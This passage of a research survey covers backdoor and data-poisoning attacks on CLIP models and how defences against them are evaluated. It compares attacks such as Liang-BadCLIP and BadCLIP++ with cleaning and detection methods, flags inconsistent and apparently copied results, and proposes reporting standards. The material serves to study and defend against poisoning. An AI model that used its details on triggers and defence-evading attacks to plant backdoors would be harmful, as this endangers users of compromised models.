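The image encoder thus carries almost all of the backdoor, even though Liang-BadCLIP trains on images and text together. The result for contrastive poisoning also fits Carlini and Terzis's original argument that varied captions cause training to change the image encoder rather than the text encoder. Replacing or cleaning only the text encoder would not help against these attacks.

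The calculation is meaningful only when the effect is large enough. For ToxicTextCLIP, the scores with both encoders clean and with both poisoned differ by only 0.0004, yet the formula would still give each encoder a share of one half. Xiang and colleagues therefore ignore the shares when this difference is below 0.05.

Swapping encoders also works only because the clean and poisoned models start from the same weights, which keeps their embeddings compatible. Embeddings from two models trained from scratch with different random initial weights would not normally be compatible. The test is therefore better suited to poisoning during fine-tuning than to poisoning during training from scratch.

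Singh and colleagues write that their attack does not simply transfer to large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, because these models use only CLIP's image encoder and the backdoor is not effective without the text encoder. This claim is too general. The swaps show that the poisoned text encoder is unnecessary, and the classifiers trained on image embeddings show that some backdoors need no text encoder at all. However, neither paper tested a backdoored encoder inside a large vision-language model.

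### How far the audit's results reach

The retrieval scores are harder to interpret than the classification scores. Singh and colleagues also tested retrieval with Liang-BadCLIP and found an ASR of 99.8% on ResNet-50 and 96.8% on ViT-B/32 before cleaning, compared with 0.01% in the audit. They used a triggered photo to search for captions, so the trigger entered through the image encoder. Xiang and colleagues seem to search in the other direction, with text queries. Their score of 0.01% shows little about retrieval in general, because the attack was not designed to respond to text queries.

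Some of the audit's additional tests on COCO have the same problem. Four of the attacks have no text trigger, so the query is the same with and without the attack, and the reported change is exactly zero on every measure. By the audit's own rule, these entries should probably be marked "not applicable".

Another test compares a poisoned CLIP model with a clean one when each picks the best of ten images for a query. Liang-BadCLIP lowered the share of airplanes chosen from 38.4% to 23.1% without any text trigger. This measures how poisoning changed the model's ordinary choices, not whether the backdoor works.

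The audit treats ToxicTextCLIP as evidence that poisoning captions does not give an attacker control through the text encoder. That conclusion is based on a weak reproduction, which reached only 21.5% on Hit@5 even with its best settings, while Yao and colleagues reported more than 80%.

In reranking, the attack could also raise the score by at most 1.5 points, because an airplane already ranked first for 98.5% of queries in the reference condition, without the trigger. Xiang and colleagues' own attack, which does work through the text encoder, raised the score from 3.5% to 100% in its reranking test. A change in a score is therefore hard to judge without the starting value.

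All five attacks use the same architecture, and most of the tests use CIFAR-10. The three attacks that work through the image encoder all score so close to 1 on CIFAR-10 that the audit doesn't show which is strongest. The encoder swaps are the most convincing evidence because their differences are far too large to come from the choice of test images or the small variation between seeds. How well the pattern holds for larger models, or for models poisoned from scratch, is still unknown.

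### Why detection scores can't rank cleaning methods

Some defences leave the model unchanged and try to detect triggered images when they arrive. Niu and colleagues' method, BDetCLIP, measures an image's similarity to detailed class descriptions and to captions that contain unrelated sentences. The similarity changes less between the two for triggered images than for clean ones, so the method rejects images whose change is below a threshold.

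Researchers evaluate such a detector by its true positive rate, the share of triggered images it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of clean images it wrongly rejects. Both rates depend on the detection threshold. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random triggered image receives a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

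Niu and colleagues state that AUROC can't be compared directly with ASR. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.990 for the patch with "ant" as the target, but the poisoned model still had an ASR of 98.3%. A cleaning method tries to lower the ASR, while a detector leaves it unchanged.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can let through different numbers of triggered images. One detector might rank 90% of triggered images above every clean image, and the remaining 10% above only 90% of the clean ones. Another might rank every triggered image above 99% of clean images but below the other 1%. Both have an AUROC of 0.99. If the defender allows no false alarms, the first catches 90% of triggered images and the second catches none.

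A cleaning method can also improve detection without lowering the ASR much, so the ASR alone can understate its effect. For Liang-BadCLIP, CleanCLIP raised BDetCLIP's AUROC from 0.694 to 0.909, but the ASR was still 90.2% after cleaning.

Other detectors judge whole models. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) searches for a faint pattern that sends unrelated images to one class, and flags the model if one class is unusually easy to reach. It classified 47 of 50 prompt-tuned models correctly, with an AUROC of 0.973. This is similar to BDetCLIP's scores but is calculated over models rather than images. The paper also uses an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, to measure how well the method identifies the target class.

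A detector's accuracy also depends on the mix of clean and backdoored models. Jindal and colleagues used ten datasets and four attacks, along with clean models. If the 50 models include one clean model and one model per attack for each dataset, 40 of them have a backdoor, and a detector that flagged every model would be right 80% of the time.

To compare an image detector with a method that cleans the model, researchers would have to measure the detector and the poisoned model together at a fixed detection threshold. They could report the share of triggered images that pass the detector and receive the target label, and the share of clean images that pass and receive the correct label. These figures can be compared with a cleaned model's ASR and clean accuracy if both defences are applied to the same poisoned checkpoint and tested on the same images.

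## Joint re-runs, shared code and reporting standards

Some papers run many attacks and defences with the same model, data and test, which should remove most obstacles to a fair comparison. Three papers from 2026 do this on a fairly large scale: *BadCLIP++*, the CASCADE paper by Chen and colleagues, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's paper on CLIPGuard, a defence that looks for suspicious regions of an image and paints over them. Each paper also introduces a new method, which performs best overall in that paper's comparison.

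### Three comparisons from 2026

| | *BadCLIP++* | Chen and colleagues | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | Attack | Search for poisoned training pairs | Filter for input images |
| Compared with | 12 attacks, 19 defences | 9 attacks, 8 defences | 7 kinds of trigger, 4 defences |
| Image encoder | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| Poisoned data | 1,500 of 500,000 pairs from CC3M (0.3%) | 0.5% of CC3M | 10% of STL-10 or Imagenette |
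| Target class | Banana | Banana | One fixed class, not named |
| Main test | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | STL-10 and Imagenette, 10 classes each |
| Settings of rival defences | Listed for each | Official code, "same settings" | Not given |

*BadCLIP++* tests the widest range of defences. Four clean the model by fine-tuning, three detect backdoored models, five detect triggered images, and seven filter the training data or change the training. The fine-tuning defences all use 100,000 clean pairs, a learning rate of 0.0000045, a batch size of 64 and ten epochs. The paper's attack still has an ASR between 96.3% and 99.99% after fine-tuning.

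The abstract goes further and reports an ASR above 99.90% under all nineteen defences. The results give an ASR for only eight of them, and four of those are below 99.90% (98.67%, 97.05%, 96.32% and 0.37%). The 0.37% was under SafeCLIP, but it does not show that the defence worked, because SafeCLIP training cut even an unpoisoned model's accuracy from 59.7% to 20.9%. The adaptation of SafeCLIP to fine-tuning had failed, much as it did for Singh and colleagues.

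Chen and colleagues report that CASCADE lowered the average ASR on ImageNet from 80.37% to 0.12%, with an average clean accuracy of 58.2%. InverTune, the closest rival, reached an ASR of 0.46% and a clean accuracy of 55.9%, while CleanCLIP reached 19.7% and 54.3%. However, these methods do different jobs. CASCADE removes suspicious pairs and then trains on the rest. It apparently starts from OpenAI's clean weights, since training from scratch on CC3M gives far lower accuracy. CleanCLIP has to repair a model that is already poisoned, which makes accuracy harder to preserve.

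CLIPGuard covers one part of an image at a time, measures how far the embedding moves, and replaces the regions that move it suspiciously far. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that it cut the average ASR from 98.1% to 4.2% for four older kinds of trigger. The four defences it was compared with left the average ASR between 19.3% and 41.2%. It is unclear what those defences were, because the paper describes PAR as a method that adapts prompts, although PAR fine-tunes CLIP's encoders. One of the paper's seven triggers, misleading words written in the image, also works on CLIP without any poisoning, so a cleaning method has no backdoor to remove.

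All three papers seem to have tuned their own method on results like the ones they report. *BadCLIP++* sets one of its loss weights to the value that gave the highest attack success rate. Chen and colleagues chose CASCADE's main settings from its detection results, and CLIPGuard's grid size comes from a comparison of attack success rates. None of the papers describes a similar search for each competing method.

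### When two papers test the same pair

Several attack-defence combinations appear in more than one of these papers. The table gives the ASR on ImageNet or Imagenette after the defence, with clean accuracy in brackets. CleanerCLIP is a variant of CleanCLIP that adds altered captions to break the link between trigger and target.

| Attack and defence | *BadCLIP++* | Chen and colleagues | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
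|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CleanCLIP | 17.13% (53.72%) | 17.13% (53.72%) | 9.12% or 12.12% (56.54%) |
| Patch, CleanerCLIP | 38.77% (54.22%) | 0.45% (52.64%) | 7.15% (57.17%) |
| Patch, RoCLIP | 91.06% (57.90%) | 2.36% (40.37%) | – |
| Blended, CleanerCLIP | 14.05% (54.40%) | 12.84% (52.61%) | 12.84% (52.61%) |
| Liang-BadCLIP, CleanCLIP | 89.60% (53.98%) | 89.60% (53.98%) | 61.10% (53.80%) |
| Liang-BadCLIP, CleanerCLIP | 1.61% (52.95%) | 17.85% (51.29%) | 19.87% (52.61%) |
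| Liang-BadCLIP, RoCLIP | 90.13% (57.91%) | 47.20% (49.18%) | – |

The largest disagreement is over RoCLIP against the patch, where the reported ASRs differ by almost 89 percentage points. The poisoning rate is an unlikely cause, because Chen and colleagues used the higher rate and still got the lower ASR. The strength of the training is a more likely cause. *BadCLIP++* used a learning rate of 0.000001 for RoCLIP, which barely changed the model. Chen and colleagues' accuracy of 40% suggests that RoCLIP changed their model far more. Singh and colleagues also saw both ASR and accuracy fall when they raised RoCLIP's learning rate.

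That explanation does not work for CleanerCLIP. Chen and colleagues report a much lower ASR than *BadCLIP++* does for the patch but a higher one for Liang-BadCLIP, with lower accuracy in both cases. The ranking of defences also changes. Against the patch, CleanCLIP beats CleanerCLIP by about 22 points in *BadCLIP++* but loses to it by about 17 in Chen and colleagues' paper. The cause remains unknown because only *BadCLIP++* lists its CleanerCLIP settings.

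The exact matches are as much of a problem as the disagreements. The first two papers report the same ASR and accuracy after CleanCLIP, to two decimal places, but before cleaning the patch had an ASR of 97.0% in one paper and 100% in the other. The two poisoned models were evidently different, so cleaning them is very unlikely to have produced identical figures. This strengthens the earlier suspicion that the two papers' CleanCLIP results have a common source.

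Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results for blended triggers after CleanerCLIP match those of Chen and colleagues, although they used a different encoder, a poisoning rate 20 times as high and a test with ten classes instead of a thousand. For printed objects after CleanerCLIP, they report an ASR of 32.69% and an accuracy of 54.18%; *BadCLIP++* reports the same figures for BadEncoder, a different attack. For Liang-BadCLIP, they give the same ASR on STL-10 as on Imagenette, both after CleanerCLIP (19.87%) and after PAR (30.40%).

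Two tables give different values for CleanCLIP against the patch, 9.12% and 12.12%, for what looks like the same experiment. Each table's average agrees with its own value, so the difference is not just a misprint in one cell. A joint table does not guarantee that all its results come from one setup.

### Scores that contradict each other

A reader can sometimes check a baseline's results without running anything. Chen and colleagues compare CASCADE with DAO, Huang and colleagues' detector of poisoned training images. They report DAO's AUROC and its false positive rate when the threshold is low enough to catch all poisoned pairs. If that false positive rate is f, the true positive rate is already 1 for every false positive rate above f. The area under the curve must then satisfy

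$$\text{AUROC}\ge 1-f$$

For blended triggers, f is 3.33%, so the AUROC must be at least 0.967, but the paper reports 0.845. For the patch, the AUROC must be at least 0.979, but the paper reports 0.953. Either the two scores come from different runs or at least one is wrong. CASCADE has the better averages whichever score is wrong, so the discrepancy affects how weak DAO appears more than it affects the ranking.

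*BadCLIP++* evaluates detectors of triggered images by AUPR, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged images that carry the trigger) against recall (the share of triggered images that are flagged). Higher AUPR normally means better detection, but the paper treats lower values as better. Triggered images make up 30% of the test set, so random guessing scores about 30%.

BDetCLIP scores 17.4% for the new attack and between 17.6% and 18.0% for five others. A detector that ranked every triggered image below every clean one would get the lowest possible score. For a share π of triggered images, that is

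$$\text{AUPR}_{\min}=1+\frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi}=1+\frac{0.7\,\ln 0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.168$$

BDetCLIP's ranking is therefore almost perfectly reversed, probably because it treats low scores as suspicious while the AUPR calculation treated high scores as suspicious. With the sign reversed, BDetCLIP would detect the new attack about as well as it detects a plain patch. That would contradict the paper's conclusion that the attack is nearly indistinguishable from benign images at this stage. It would also be surprising, since BDetCLIP did much worse on Liang-BadCLIP in Niu and colleagues' own tests. The raw scores for each image would show whether the sign was wrong.

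### How research on image classifiers dealt with this

Researchers studying ordinary image classifiers had the same difficulty some years earlier. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2021) re-tested published poisoning and backdoor attacks under the same conditions. The attacks were highly sensitive to the test setup, including data augmentation, the victim model's architecture and dataset size, and the paper proposed a standard benchmark.

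*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) added a shared codebase with eight attacks and nine defences. It tested every attack against each defence and with no defence, at five poisoning rates, on five models and four datasets, for 8,000 evaluations in total. Unlike the three CLIP comparisons, neither paper was promoting a new attack or defence.

The shared code and the complete grid of results would carry over well to CLIP, but the list of settings would have to grow, because a classifier has no captions, usually doesn't start from a checkpoint trained on 400 million pairs, and has only one obvious test. Compute is also a constraint, since 8,000 evaluations would take about 16,000 GPU-hours at the earlier estimate of about two GPU-hours per cleaning run for CleanCLIP on ResNet-50.

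A smaller grid could still be useful. Ten attacks on two encoders, with three poisoned models for each combination, would need 60 poisoning runs. Applying six defences once to each model would add 360 cleaning runs. At two GPU-hours per run, the total is 840 GPU-hours, roughly what it takes to train eight CLIP models on CC3M from scratch. Larger encoders would need more compute.

### One protocol for every method?

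A fixed protocol would help because researchers have many settings to choose from and usually want a particular method to win. If everyone cleans the same poisoned models with the same data and the same amount of training, a difference in ASR is more likely to come from the methods. *BadCLIP++* comes close to this with its four fine-tuning defences.

But using the same recipe for every method, with a fixed learning rate, can favour some methods over others. Under that recipe, CleanCLIP reduced the patch's ASR to 17.1%, while TSC, a defence that retrains the model in two stages, left it at 93.9%. TSC may be weak on CLIP, or it may need a higher learning rate, as CleanCLIP did against the striped patch. Researchers can also design new methods around a protocol once it is public.

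Attacks can have the same problem. Two of the twelve rival attacks in *BadCLIP++* had an ASR below 3% before any defence. VLTrojan comes from work on models that generate text about images. The other, mmPoison, puts the trigger only on pictures of cats during training, so a test on all kinds of images may not suit it. Chen and colleagues also got a low ASR for mmPoison, 17.8%. If an attack didn't work before the defence, an ASR of 0.04% after CleanCLIP can't be used to judge the defence.

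A reasonable compromise would use the same poisoned models, clean data and tests for every defence, but let researchers tune each defence's settings within an equal limit on runs. They would choose settings using only what a real defender can measure, such as clean accuracy. They would still report attacks that fail before cleaning, but leave them out of a defence's average.

### Access to code, data and models

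A method is much easier to re-run when its authors share their materials. The CleanCLIP and Liang-BadCLIP groups released code and models, which allowed Singh and colleagues to re-test the original Liang-BadCLIP model with better-tuned cleaning. Singh and colleagues could not find code for several other defences. They obtained SafeCLIP's poisoned images privately from its authors, and another group might not get the same help.

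Missing code also affects which methods appear in a comparison. Chen and colleagues left out two defences because their code was unavailable and their experimental setups did not match. One of them, UBT, identifies suspicious pairs and makes the model unlearn them. UBT does appear in *BadCLIP++*, whose first author, unlike Chen and colleagues, co-wrote the UBT paper. Of the defences tested there, UBT makes the new attack stand out most: it reduced the ASR of all twelve rival attacks to 4.3% or less, but left the new attack's ASR at 98.7%.

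Reproducing a result requires the settings as well as the code. Chen and colleagues used official code for the rival defences, but a reader still can't tell which learning rate produced their RoCLIP result. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy link to a code repository, but their paper gives no settings for the four defences they compare with. Providing a configuration file for each row of a results table would solve this with almost no effort.

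Xiang and colleagues are unusually open about what is missing from their audit of backdoored CLIP models. They list their hardware and main software versions, but have no file fixing the version of every package. They also did not archive the list of COCO samples used in their final retrieval and reranking tests. Another group could draw new samples, but the scores might change because reranking depends on which ten candidates are compared.

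They also distinguish three kinds of gap that papers often mix up: a test that does not apply to the attack, a test that nobody ran, and a result whose files are missing. A dash in a table could mean any of these.

### Should researchers release backdoored models?

A public backdoored checkpoint lets others test a new defence on the same model, but it could also end up in a real product. Xiang and colleagues point out that model hubs make it easy to adopt a checkpoint whose training history users can't inspect. They plan to prioritise releasing evaluation code, interface specifications and aggregate results, and they argue against releasing ready-to-use poisoned checkpoints.

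Withholding a checkpoint probably does little to stop a determined attacker, who can poison a small public model in a few GPU-hours. Attack code may be more dangerous to release, since it can produce backdoors beyond the single trigger and target in a checkpoint. The stronger concern about checkpoints is accidental use. Someone may copy a file to another site without its warning label, and later users would see a model with normal accuracy.

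For older attacks with a harmless target such as "banana", the scientific benefit seems to outweigh this risk, particularly if researchers share the checkpoint on request and publish its trigger and a digital fingerprint of the file. The case for sharing is weaker for new backdoors that no available defence removes.

Publishing the model's prediction for every test image is a safer alternative. It would let others recalculate the ASR with or without the target class, check for copied results and estimate sampling error, but it would not let them test a new defence.

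### A minimum reporting list

The table below lists twelve items, each with a case in which omitting it or getting it wrong caused a problem or could have. The last column gives the values for one published experiment, the patch attack followed by CleanCLIP in *BadCLIP++*.

| What to report | Why it matters | Patch and CleanCLIP in *BadCLIP++* |
|---|---|---|
| Attack setting and starting weights | Bansal and colleagues needed 20 times as many poisoned pairs in fine-tuning as from scratch for a similar ASR | Fine-tuning of OpenAI's ResNet-50 |
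| Poison count and number of training pairs | Later papers give three different poisoning rates for CleanCLIP | 1,500 of 500,000 pairs from CC3M |
| Trigger pattern, size, strength and position | CleanCLIP left 14.5% for a noise patch and 62.3% for a striped one | 16×16 noise patch; described as both in a corner and at a random position |
| Target, poisoned captions and test captions | With one trigger and one poisoning rate, six caption styles gave ASRs from 0.03% to 91.8% in *BadCLIP++* | "Banana"; one fixed poisoned caption; test captions not given |
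| Poisoning recipe | 300 poisoned pairs gave an ASR of 50% in one paper and 98% in another | Learning rate 0.000001, batch size 128, 10 "iterations", presumably epochs; optimiser not named |
| Cleaning data and recipe | Tripling CleanCLIP's learning rate cut the ASR by 72 points | 100,000 pairs, AdamW, learning rate 0.0000045, batch size 64, 10 epochs; weight of the second loss not given |
| How the settings were chosen | Two groups got 89.6% and 40.1% for CleanCLIP on Liang-BadCLIP | Subsets of CC3M used to "align" settings; no search range |
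| Test set, exact formula and direction of each score | A detector's AUPR was probably upside down | ImageNet; unclear whether banana images count towards the ASR |
| Accuracy and ASR before and after, plus the defence's effect on a clean model | SafeCLIP's low ASR came with the collapse of even a clean model | Accuracy 58.67% to 53.72%, ASR 97.00% to 17.13%; clean model's accuracy 59.69% to 55.44% |
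| Number of runs and their spread | Two small models with the same recipe had z-scores of 5.4 and 0.3 | One value, no spread |
| Whether each number is new or copied | Results for printed objects match those for other attacks in other papers | Not stated; the results after cleaning also appear in Chen and colleagues |
| Code, configuration files, sample lists and access to models | Chen and colleagues left out two defences, partly for lack of code | Mentions released methods, but not where to find them |

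This experiment is better documented than many, but anyone repeating it would have to guess the patch's position, the optimiser used for poisoning, the weight of CleanCLIP's second loss and the captions used in the test. The clean model's result is especially useful and rarely reported. Cleaning lowered its accuracy by 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the poisoned model, so most of the loss came from the cleaning recipe rather than the backdoor.
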